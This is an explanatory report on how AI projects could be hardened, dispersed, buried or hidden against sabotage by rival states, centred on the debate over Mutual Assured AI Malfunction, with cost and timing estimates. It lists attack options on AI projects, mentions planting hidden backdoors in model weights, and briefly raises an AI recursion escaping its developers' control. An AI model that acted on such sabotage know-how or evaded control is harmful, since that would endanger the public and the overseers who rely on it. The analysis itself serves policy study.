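# Hiding, dispersing and hardening AI projects against attack by rivals

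## What an attack on an AI project can destroy, and how its owner can respond

To protect a project from attack by a rival state, governments and companies that build advanced AI can bury it, spread it over many sites, copy it, keep spare equipment, move it abroad, hide it or run it among civilian computers. Interest in these measures grew in 2025, when several strategists argued that great powers could deter one another from racing to superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task) by threatening to disable a rival's project. How well that threat deters depends on what an attack would destroy and how fast the owner could recover.

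Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. In September the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a report that raised military strikes on Chinese data centres as a way to keep China from being first to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). According to the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), critics widely called the proposal reckless. A disabling attack here means any act meant to stop or delay a rival's AI project, from a missile strike to quietly altering a few lines of code.

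### How developers make and run a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the largest scale of its day. It is a neural network, which consists of a long list of numbers, called the model weights, and rules for combining them to turn an input into an output. To train it, the developer starts with random weights, feeds the network a batch of text, code or images, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. The developer repeats this with new batches for weeks or months. The arithmetic is far too much for one chip, so the developer divides it among many thousands of specialised chips, which have to pool their adjustments after almost every batch. The chips are therefore packed close together in a cluster, with very fast links between them. The processing power they supply is called compute.

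During a training run, the software regularly saves a checkpoint containing the current weights and whatever else it needs to resume. If hardware fails or the model starts to get worse, staff resume from the last good checkpoint. Further rounds of training then refine the model and produce the finished weights.

Running a finished model demands much less of the links between chips than training one does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an arms-control proposal that relies on this difference. An inspector could let 128 chips communicate with each other at full speed but give them only a low-bandwidth connection to the outside. The group could still answer text queries efficiently, because text takes up little bandwidth, but it could not efficiently join a large training run, because the weight adjustments would be too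 large for the connection.

A model's finished weights are tiny compared with the machinery that produced them. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model.

Besides chips, an AI project needs a grid connection or on-site generators, transformers, cooling equipment, fibre-optic lines, and people to operate the site and design the training runs. Few data centres do only one job. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, points out that the same site may be used for experiments, training and running models for customers. An attack on one may therefore shut down a commercial service without stopping the training run, or it may stop both.

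### The size of the sites

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, as the largest in operation, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of power for computing equipment as of November 2026. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee follows at about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Roughly one in five of the site estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

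Chips differ in speed, so analysts also measure sites in H100-equivalents, each equal to the compute of one Nvidia H100 chip. The record for a single site rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, and Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every seven months. The record for electrical power has doubled only every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because newer chips do more work per watt.

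China's sites are smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 MW of power and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. It has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the leading site by that measure. Epoch AI's figures imply that Horinger also needs about two and a half times as much electricity per unit of compute as Colossus 2. A Chinese project that relied on the same Huawei chips would therefore have to bury, cool or hide a larger plant for the same computing capacity.

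Large AI data centres are conspicuous and few, but they hold only part of the world's AI compute. The 86 sites that Epoch AI tracked in September 2026 held an estimated 44% of it. Destroying even one site may take many separate hits, because Epoch AI can count several buildings up to about 10 km apart as a single data centre.

Developers take the largest AI data centers from empty land to operation in under two years, at a cost that Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts in the tens of billions of dollars. That build time is a rough guide to how long a destroyed site would take to replace, if the chips, grid equipment and money were available.

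### Denial, punishment and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Deterrence means discouraging someone from an act by making it seem not worth doing. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours halting the development of superintelligence, distinguishes deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment. In deterrence by denial, the other side expects its act to fail. The standard example is arming an ally so that it could probably repel an invasion. In deterrence by punishment, the act might succeed, but the consequences would leave the other side worse off, as with economic sanctions after an invasion. Scholars often regard denial as more stable and less likely to escalate, but it may not deter at all unless failure is close to certain.

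In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. It describes a deterrence regime for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the premise that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into an irreversible advantage. Each would threaten to sabotage any project it saw as an imminent danger to its survival, and the threat of sabotage would lead each to hold back. MAIM is mainly a threat of denial, because the attack is meant to disable the project before it succeeds, whereas the nuclear doctrine is a threat of punishment, since neither side can stop the other's missiles. MAIM's most escalatory options,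 which include attacks on assets unrelated to AI, are closer to punishment. Critics doubt that such a regime would be stable. Either way, it has two physical requirements: a rival must detect the dangerous project in time and be able to disable it.

An owner who protects a project targets one or both of those requirements. Protection also gives the owner a means of deterrence by denial, because a rival who expects an attack to fail has less reason to launch it.

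### What each kind of loss costs the owner

Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists China's options for attacking an American project, from least to most severe: cyberattacks on training runs, untraceable sabotage (hired criminals cutting fibre-optic cables or damaging grid connections), repeated assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missiles, tactical nuclear weapons, and high-altitude nuclear detonations whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across much of the continent. Delaney counts China as having carried out its threat if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months. Delay is the right measure because almost everything these attacks would destroy can be replaced.

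Take the chips. Suppose that a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year (a round number for illustration) and that an attacker destroys 90% of it in one night. If new chips keep arriving on the old schedule, the country is back to its former stock in about 11 months. But a rival would be less worried about today's stock than about the larger one that some future system requires. The general formula is

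delay = T × log₂(1 + f/k)

where T is the doubling time, f the share destroyed, and k the stock that the future system needs, as a multiple of the stock on the day of the attack. With f at 0.9 and k at 4, the delay falls to three and a half months. Even the destruction of every chip in the country would then cost less than four months, short of Delaney's threshold. The reason is simple enough: when a stock grows this fast, most of the chips that matter do not exist yet.

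These figures are optimistic for the owner because they assume that someone still finances and insures new data centres, that the factories are untouched, and that the attacker does not strike again. But they leave out an easy remedy, which is to reassign surviving chips from customers to the researchers.

Power, cooling and network links are easier to damage than the chips, and a saboteur can reach them with less risk of being noticed. The chips survive such an attack, so the owner loses the time that repairs take. The exception is an attack by electromagnetic pulse, which Delaney thinks could set AI development back by years with a small number of nuclear detonations. However, a state that chose this option would have begun a nuclear war.

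Weights are different because they are information. An attacker who corrupts a training run destroys the work done since the last good checkpoint. MIRI expects developers to notice the damage and return to that checkpoint, because they watch a model's performance closely during training. If the attacker destroyed every checkpoint, the developers would have to start the run again. Once the weights are finished and the owner has stored copies in several places, a strike on the original site cannot deprive the owner of them, so the attacker would have to try to destroy the chips that could run them. The window for denial is the period in which an attack could still keep a rival from obtaining a given capability. For any one model, it may close within hours of the end of training. Theft leaves the owner's copy in place but narrows the owner's lead.

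Delaney notes that China might also attack an American model's weights more subtly, by planting a hidden backdoor or merely claiming to have planted one. The model would still work, but its owner might not dare to use it for anything military. How long that doubt lasts depends on how well the owner can inspect the model. If inspection fails, the remedy is to retrain the model from a state that everyone trusts.

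Staff are harder to replace than cables. Killing or recruiting a few key people would slow a project, but it would probably not end one in which hundreds of others know the methods. The loss would matter even less if AI systems took over much of the research. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States could build superintelligence under government protection, treats insiders as a serious weakness, mostly because they could spy for a rival. An insider who can copy files can usually damage them too.

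Of the attacks that delay a project, an attack on its supply chain comes closest to denial. Scher and Thiergart describe the chain that produces AI chips as narrow, with few enough links for governments to monitor, which means an attacker can find those links too. The sum above assumes that new chips keep arriving. An attack on the factories would stop them until someone rebuilt the factories or found another supplier. The project would still have the chips already in place, so an attacker would gain most by striking early, when evidence that the project is dangerous is thinnest. An attacker can also use the supply chain to get inside a data centre. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that foreign-made components could bring Chinese trojan horses into the most sensitive American data centres, and that the remedies involve hard trade-offs.

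None of these losses would permanently stop an owner who is determined to continue. Past sabotage also suggests this. According to MIRI, Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips of various makes, run by various operators, would be harder to hit all at once. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, players for the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed both but stopped neither. The essay reports that not even missile strikes had halted development in any game observed so far. These games are weak evidence, since there were only a few and the players relied on the designers' guesses about what sabotage can do.

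An attack that only delays a project can still be enough for a rival. A rival nine months behind gains a great deal from an attack that delays the leader by twelve months, but nothing decisive from one that delays it by four. So the value of a protective measure is the number of months of delay it prevents, and it matters most when it brings the delay below what the attacker needs. The months spent putting the measure in place count against it. Delaney observes that defending against such attacks would take the United States much time and money, and China could use that time to catch up. A bunker that saves eight months after an attack but holds the project up for ten months beforehand is not worth building, unless its existence prevents the attack.

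### The owner's countermeasures

Seven kinds of protection recur in the debate.

- Hardening makes a facility able to withstand attack, through burial, reinforcement, air defence or redundant supplies of power and cooling.
- Dispersal divides a project among sites so that no single attack stops it, with training methods in which distant groups of chips exchange updates only rarely.
- Copying puts weights and checkpoints in enough places that an attacker cannot destroy them all.
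- Stockpiling builds up a reserve of chips, spare parts and chipmaking equipment from which to replace losses.
- Relocation moves the project to places that a rival would find harder to reach or riskier to hit, such as an ally's territory, the seabed or orbit.
- Concealment keeps a facility hidden from rivals, or leaves it out of a declaration that a treaty requires (an undeclared data centre).
- Mixing places strategic work among civilian computing, so that a rival cannot tell which machines to hit or cannot hit them without harming the public.

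Each of the seven responses protects only some targets. Copying the weights preserves them but does not protect the chips that run them, and spare chips are no help while the power is off. Most of the seven do little to protect the staff.

Whether a protective measure works depends on how many months it saves the project and how many it takes. This can vary with the type of attack, since concrete stops some bombs but doesn't stop insiders.

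Whether a rival can see a project matters just as much. States watch each other with satellites, signals intelligence and other remote methods, which diplomats call national technical means. Epoch AI learns a good deal from commercial satellite images and building permits, and often estimates a site's power from the cooling equipment visible outside. Smaller sites are harder to find. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to trying to detect secret data centres, partly because improvements in distributed training will let many sites work as one. A defence can also discourage an attack only if the rival knows about it. Air defences that a rival can count may do so, but a secret bunker helps only once the attack has come.

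The rival might respond to protection by giving up on attacking, using a heavier weapon, protecting its own project, or striking at once, before the protection is finished. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Zachary Burdette and Demelash ask what could tempt states into war to secure the advantages of advanced AI or deny them to a rival. Protection directly affects that temptation, because a government that sees its rival begin a two-year excavation knows it has about two years in which a strike would still be easy.

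## Three views on whether AI projects should stay exposed

A great power could damage any of today's large AI projects, and strategists disagree about whether to fix this weakness. Supporters of MAIM want projects to stay exposed, because a rival has less reason to go to war over a project early if it can still stop the project later. Others want the United States to protect its projects so well that threats against them no longer work. A looser group of critics doubts that anyone should rely on threats of sabotage for safety, but they disagree about what to do instead.

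### Keeping projects exposed

The case starts from a rival's fear that another country alone will possess superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares such a country to the conquistadors who overwhelmed the Aztecs. It could develop new weapons faster than anyone could copy them, and might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. A small lead could be enough to gain this advantage. The paper stresses the danger of an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research entirely and design their own successors. Replying to critics in September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja did not dispute that the United States and China were only months apart, but argued that a few months would matter far more once one side's research ran at machine speed. A recursion might also escape its developers' control, which would alarm allies as well as enemies.

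Promises would not remove that fear. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands also routinely prepare to sabotage their rivals' technology. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore regard the danger of attack as a product of the race itself, and they present MAIM as a way to give it some order. States would tell each other which projects alarm them, with a recursion as the clearest case, and work towards inspecting each other's data centres. They would respond to a dangerous project in steps, starting with minor sabotage, to give its owner a chance to back down. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt predict that mutual threats of this kind will become the default regime as nations recognise the possibility.

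Protecting AI projects would get in the way of MAIM, and for now it would also be a poor use of resources. Frontier data centres are too large and too hot to bury easily. Security at most labs is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A country that tried to fix all of this would fall behind in research. Hendrycks and Khoja count this as one of MAIM's benefits, because even if nobody carries out an attack, a state determined to build superintelligence has to spend on defences what it would rather spend on research.

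Hendrycks and Khoja worry more about what other states would infer from fortification. If a state refused inspections, carried on through minor sabotage and began to harden its data centres, they write, others would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions" and could justifiably consider "sober next steps". They do not say what those steps would be, but the milder ones would already have failed. The inference depends heavily on the refusal of inspections. Hardening alone proves little, since an owner who had watched Iran bomb data centres in the Gulf would have an innocent reason for it.

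Exposure also lets rivals stop a project by milder means, since they don't need missiles if a cyberattack would work. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its best models.

Technology may make AI projects easier to protect than they are now. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an essay by two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Khoja wrote that states should work to preserve the mutual vulnerability of their projects even if development comes to need less concentrated compute or projects become harder to spy on. States that preferred this arrangement could agree to keep their compute centralised when they no longer had to. They could disclose how much they had, where it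 was and what it was doing, and leave it unhardened. A single state could impose some of these terms, for instance by threatening to disable any project that tried to build a large underground data centre. Other terms would need both sides' consent, as the superpowers' limits on missile defence did in 1972.

In the same reply, Khoja conceded that a state determined to escape MAIM would have several attractive ways to do so, including hardening, dispersal and concealment. He also agreed that doubts about whether an attack would succeed make MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence. He thought these problems mattered little while security was terrible and frontier data centres were few, but that states would eventually have to deal with them. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want MAIM only to hold off the most destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that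 is easier to verify.

### Protecting them

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that MAIM would last even that long, because its central threat is weak. Nobody can be as confident that an attack would stop an AI project as a nuclear power is that its missiles would get through. The project's owner might rebuild the data centres or move the training elsewhere, or might already have put the important work underground.

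A little algebra shows why the odds matter so much. Let p be the chance that an attack stops the project, L the loss that the attacker would suffer if the project succeeded, and R the cost of the owner's retaliation, which the attacker bears whether or not the attack works. Attacking makes sense only if

p × L > R, or equivalently p > R/L

Suppose, for illustration, that American retaliation would be half as bad for China as American domination. China should then attack only if its chance of success is above 50%. If protection lowers that chance from 70% to 30%, an attack stops making sense. Once American leaders know this, the threat of attack no longer restrains them.

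Wildeford and Delaney sketch a strategy that changes both sides of the inequality. The United States would harden its AI projects, which lowers p, and commit itself in advance to massive retaliation, which raises R. It would also hide the state of its AI development so that China could not judge when or where to strike. Part of the groundwork already exists, since the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Faced with possible nuclear retaliation, Chinese leaders might decide to risk American domination rather than attack. Khoja accepts that a threat of all-out retaliation could work, and calls it "effective hardening", but he thinks it would be destabilising.

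The inequality also shows a weakness in this argument. If domination would be as complete as Hendrycks and colleagues believe, L is enormous, and even poor odds may justify a strike. Wildeford and Delaney therefore also dispute that L is so large. They point out that progress between 2022 and 2025 came at a manageable pace, with China only about six months behind, and that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A country that hardened its nuclear forces could probably still retaliate against a rival with better AI. Khoja replies that L depends on the gap between the two countries, and that a recursion could turn a short delay into a large gap. He thinks stealing a model's weights is arguably itself a disabling attack, because it narrows that gap.

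The two sides also disagree about how closely MAIM needs to resemble nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney list features of nuclear deterrence that MAIM lacks, including an unmistakable trigger and certainty about who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so nobody has to survive a first strike to carry out the threat. The owner of a ruined training run has lost it whether or not they learn who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja also note that the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks would trigger a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. These answers are fair, but they don't raise p.

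Protection would give the United States the option of a decisive victory. MAIM would lock in the present balance of power, and Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States would be giving up a chance to use AI to make the world order more liberal and democratic. But they call the strategy risky and claim only that it is not obviously riskier than MAIM without close coordination over red lines. They also describe what upholding MAIM would involve, up to deliberately making AI vulnerable to attack, and leave open which course the United States should take.

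*America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, argues that the United States has no lead until it secures its labs. They wrote it after a commission that advises Congress on China had formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". National security professionals told them a race might end with China copying what it needs from an American lab close to superintelligence, quietly sabotaging the lab, and handing the stolen work to Chinese companies to finish. Racing harder would not help a lab in that position. The Harrises want a new gigawatt-scale data centre with security built in from the start, because essential infrastructure takes years to obtain and engineers cannot redesign chips overnight. In April 2025 they thought construction might have to begin within months.

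Besides protecting the project, their plan would make it part of an offensive effort to disrupt similar projects abroad, using new AI capabilities as they arrived. For China, this would raise L and lower p, and it comes close to what Hendrycks and Khoja mean by a bid for dominance.

Much of the evidence that China has penetrated American labs comes from unnamed insiders, and some passages are blacked out, so outsiders cannot easily check it. One former OpenAI researcher also offered a less flattering explanation for the company's weak security. He guessed that its leaders understood the risk but expected at most a light penalty from the government, whereas tighter security might make them lose the race. His account supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that protection trades off against competitiveness. It also suggests that companies will not pay for serious protection unless a government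 makes them.

### Delaney's odds and his advice to each side

Delaney later returned to the dispute by himself. He split the prediction that MAIM will restrain the United States into three claims and gave each a rough probability. The first is that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%). The second is that, if so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%). The third is that, if both of these hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war (about 60%). Multiplying the three gives the prediction about a 25% chance of being right. The figures are one analyst's judgement, and Delaney notes that the claims affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects strong American escalation.

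Protection most directly affects whether the United States backs down. Delaney says it might not, partly because work could continue in hardened underground data centres or through distributed training. If protection halved the probability of the United States backing down from 60% to 30%, the overall figure would drop to about 13%. It would drop further if China foresaw that an attack would fail and never attacked.

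Whether MAIM is desirable is a separate question. Delaney thinks reasonable people will disagree about it because they disagree about how bad a nuclear war would be and how valuable a future shared with China would be. They also disagree about how likely researchers are, with or without extra time, to solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. He therefore drew up two lists of policies, each for readers who have already made up their minds, and adopted neither himself.

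He argues that readers who prefer MAIM to an American race should want data centres in remote places, away from critical military and civilian infrastructure, where an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. They should want American labs to stop short of level 5, the highest standard of security against hackers, so that China can see what the labs are doing and can disable a project by cyberattack instead of bombing it. They should try to make China more aware of, and more worried about, the risks of a race to superintelligence. They should also have war plans ready in case leaders suddenly decide to halt a rival's project.

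Readers who prefer an American race should want the United States to harden data centres before it needs to, invest in distributed training, commit credibly to severe retaliation, and convince China that America does not plan to crush it. Delaney also recommends the commitment to retaliate to anyone who strongly objects to China controlling a large part of the future. Convincing China is the hardest of these, because a project's vulnerability to sabotage is the only reassurance that does not depend on a country's word, and making the project immune removes it.

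The advice on level 5 could also undermine Hendrycks and colleagues' aim of keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, because a lab that leaves its defences weak for the sake of stability with China cannot choose who else gets in. Only a few of Delaney's recommendations avoid such trade-offs. He thinks both camps should support research on verification and alignment, and both should want the American government to watch its own AI companies more closely.

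### Doubts about relying on threats

For MAIM to work, each side has to know when the other's project has become dangerous. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, Jason Ross Arnold explains why he doubts that they will. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms, which satellites can't photograph. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, using much less infrastructure than American developers, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said that it had surprised them. A breakthrough might also come too fast for anyone to react. Spies would have to watch many labs at once, including at least a dozen in the United States. A state that spies on a project closely enough to monitor it may also learn enough to copy it.

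These gaps can lead to errors in either direction. The United States might see China stockpiling high-end chips for a nationwide cloud service, mistake it for a race to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might not notice a new model architecture until too late. Because missing a breakthrough could be fatal, a frightened government will lean towards attacking early, and a rival that knows this has a reason to attack first. Concealment makes the problem worse, and Arnold expects states to conceal their progress. A government that feared sabotage would be rational to spread false information that made its AI look less advanced than it was.

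Hendrycks and Khoja accept these dangers but deny that MAIM creates them. They argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that agreed inspections would help. They also say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. Arnold's conclusion is close to theirs, since he wants to repair MAIM by tracking more signs of progress and setting clear thresholds for action.

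David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's essay on MAIM, thinks MAIM needs more than repair. He tests it against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The unwanted act must be impossible without crossing a red line that others can monitor and that the threatening state can communicate clearly. That state must be believably able and willing to carry out its threat. The penalty it threatens must outweigh the gains from the act, and the other side must respond to incentives at all.

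Abecassis considers the red lines MAIM's main failing. A line at fully automated AI research is about as late as possible and leaves little room for error. States would also approach it gradually, so an attack may never be plainly justified. Inspections could help, but he finds the argument for them circular, because a state has to threaten an attack to obtain inspections and does not know when to attack without them. It could break the circle only by threatening things with no clear link to dangerous AI, which would amount to a much wider conflict.

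Even a well-timed threat might not restrain anyone. Abecassis doubts that a mere delay would deter a state that sees its survival at stake. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, similarly observed that a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well carry on and hope its project survives. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a state that will not stop. Early sabotage would slow it, the threat of worse would steer it away from the riskiest methods, and its reaction would show its intentions. This reply is reasonable, but it supports MAIM more strongly as a way to slow a race than as a way to prevent one. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, doubt that any state would press on at all costs.

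The RAND authors also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and warned that a government might attack too early on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a bid for total dominance is itself unilateral and coercive, and that threatening to stop one is self-defence. The strength of their reply depends on whether the threatened state really was making such a bid, which a rival with poor intelligence may not know.

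These critics disagree more about what should replace MAIM than about its faults. Abecassis would put the red lines much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or at the concentration of compute that frontier training requires. Others could monitor both, though the earlier limits would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. He does not rule out force, and his essay opens with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. But he wants a limit that outsiders can check, so that an attack would not depend on one government's guess about what a rival's AI might soon be able to do. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to part of this. They say the inspections MAIM encourages could support earlier red lines if a recursion proved too late a trigger.

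Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, takes nearly the opposite view. He repeats the RAND critique, including its warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", and adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. (Stopping a single training run would require hitting far fewer.) But his remedy includes most of Wildeford and Delaney's alternative. The two countries would promise not to attack each other's AI. The United States would also hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure, defend it actively, harden it, and add spare capacity.

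Wildeford and Delaney's strategy is meant to keep open the chance of an American victory, whereas Mazarr's is meant to make both sides feel secure enough not to attack. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear peace held because neither superpower could disarm the other with a first strike, but MAIM would make the first strike a standing policy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a similar position in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to deter conflict by making its AI ecosystem more resilient and by learning to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. Their strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it, so it sets no limits that anyone would need to verify.

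Mazarr wants the United States to learn as much as possible about China's AI programmes while hiding parts of its own. These aims are in tension, because if China did the same, both countries would know less. Mazarr can tolerate this because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single surprise would give anyone total control. Readers who take the possibility of a recursion more seriously will find the hiding much harder to accept.

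### The points that divide them

The most practical disagreement is over whether protection is feasible, and the answer varies from measure to measure. Hendrycks and Khoja point to the difficulty of burying a data centre, while Wildeford and Delaney point to distributed training, which could make burial unnecessary. If no measure works in time, projects will stay exposed whatever anyone prefers, and states will have no protection to renounce. If several measures turn out to be cheap, owners will adopt them despite an informal understanding not to, and Khoja's mutual vulnerability will need enforcement. The choice of policy therefore matters most if protection is possible but slow and expensive.

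The three positions also depend on detection in different ways. A threat to disable any large underground data centre is empty if nobody can find the site, and Abecassis's limits on concentrated compute are empty if nobody can find the compute. Wildeford and Delaney's alternative requires a rival to see too little to plan an attack, but enough of the defences to believe that an attack would fail. The most dangerous measures may be those that a rival can partly see, such as Arnold's stockpile of chips, which is large enough to alarm a rival who cannot tell what it is for.

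The effect on the risk of war is harder to judge. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a secretive, heavily hardened race to cause panic, while Mazarr expects resilience to calm both sides. They disagree largely because they assume the rival fears different things. If Chinese leaders mainly fear an attack on their own project, protecting it should make them less anxious. If they mainly fear what an American superintelligence would do to them, protecting their own project would do little to reassure them, and American bunkers would alarm them. Mazarr cites reports that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. As long as that view holds, protection should provoke less alarm than Hendrycks and Khoja predict. But clear signs of a recursion in an American lab could change Chinese minds quickly, and by then the United States might already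 have finished its bunkers.

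## Can a frontier data centre be buried or hardened?

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss burial in one paragraph of *Superintelligence Strategy*. They write that a data centre deep underground can take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would cost several hundred billion dollars in total. They give no source or calculation for either figure. Both figures matter to their argument because if burial were quick and cheap, a threat to bomb a rival's project would soon stop being effective. Other evidence suggests that the cost figure is misleading and the time figure is pessimistic but possible.

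### The price of a bunker

Larry Hall, who owns a bunker company in Kansas, estimates that a new data centre in a nuclear-hardened bunker costs more than $2,000 a square foot in the United States, twice the price of building above ground (Jones 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*). He expects it to take over three years to build, compared with one and a half to three for a surface site. Existing bunkers are cheaper, and the lowest price his firm has quoted is $45 million for one of 54,000 square feet, or about $830 a square foot. Hall sells bunkers, so he has a reason to make them sound affordable, and most of his clients want something smaller than an average data centre.

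Even if Hall is far too optimistic, the shell is a small part of the cost, because most of the money goes on chips. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, puts the first phase of Stargate UAE, a campus in Abu Dhabi, at $30 billion for 1 gigawatt (GW). OpenAI's Abilene site has about 4 million square feet of buildings for a planned 1.2 GW, so 1 GW needs about 3.3 million. At Hall's price, an underground shell that size would cost $6.7 billion, but the owner would have spent half of that on surface buildings anyway. Burial therefore adds about $3.3 billion, or 11%, to the cost of the campus.

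More generally, if surface buildings make up a share s of a project's cost and burial multiplies their price by m, the total rises by a factor of

1 + s(m − 1)

Here s is 0.11 and m is 2. Digging deep into rock could cost far more than one of Hall's bunkers, but even at m = 10 the total would only double, to about $60 billion. The total would reach $300 billion only if m were more than 80.

A Russian estimate is similar, though reached by a different method. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that Denis Patrikeyev of the research firm iKS-Consulting expects a buried data centre to cost 30–40% more than a surface one of the same power and reliability. His estimate appears to exclude the servers. The building, power and cooling equipment commonly make up about a third of an AI data centre's full cost, and in that case burial would add 10–13% to the total.

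A cost of several hundred billion dollars is therefore plausible only for a much larger project. At the Emirati price, ten gigawatts of capacity would cost $300 billion above ground, and burial would be only a modest part of the total.

### How long the digging takes

The claim about time is harder to dismiss. The nearest thing to a gigawatt-scale data centre inside a mountain is probably a hydroelectric power station. Dinorwig in Wales, which can generate about 1.7 GW from underground caverns, took ten years to build, from 1974 to 1984. Developers now build the largest AI sites in two. A buried data centre might take less time than Dinorwig, because many of the power station's roughly 16 km of tunnels were built for far more water than a data centre would use, and a government in a hurry could work faster. A buried frontier site would probably take somewhere between Hall's three years and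 Dinorwig's ten.

An owner could shorten the job by burying only the machines that are hardest to replace. A rack of recent Nvidia chips draws about 130 kilowatts, so 1 GW supplies fewer than 8,000 racks. If each takes up five square metres, including its share of the aisles, they need about 40,000 square metres of floor, an eighth of Abilene's floor area per gigawatt. With ten-metre ceilings, the owner would have to dig out 400,000 cubic metres of rock, about three times what Norwegian engineers removed to build the Gjøvik ice hockey arena inside a mountain for the 1994 Winter Olympics.

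Besides its chambers, a buried data centre needs features that a surface one does not. CNews' *«Ростелеком» будет строить под землей дата-центры с защитой от внешних угроз* (2026) lists rock supports, waterproofing, mine ventilation, gas monitoring, escape routes, lifting gear, and power and fibre lines down from the surface among them. The rock also has to be stable and close to a large power supply, which rules out many places.

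A slow build also risks producing a site that is too small. By Epoch AI's figures, the record for a single site's electrical power doubles every ten months. If burial adds eighteen months, a frontier site will use about three and a half times as much power when the cavern opens as it would have eighteen months earlier. The owner could keep the same power supply and install newer chips, but at Epoch AI's rates, compute per watt takes about 23 months to double, and the record for a single site's compute rises tenfold in that time. Hendrycks and colleagues are right to worry about this, and argue that refitting an underground site for ten times as many chips would be prohibitively difficult. An owner could dig spare chambers in advance, which would cost little compared with the chips, but would also have to secure the extra power and cooling.

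Burying a data centre need not delay research, however. The owner can train models on the surface during the digging and then move the chips underground, though the project stays exposed to attack until the move.

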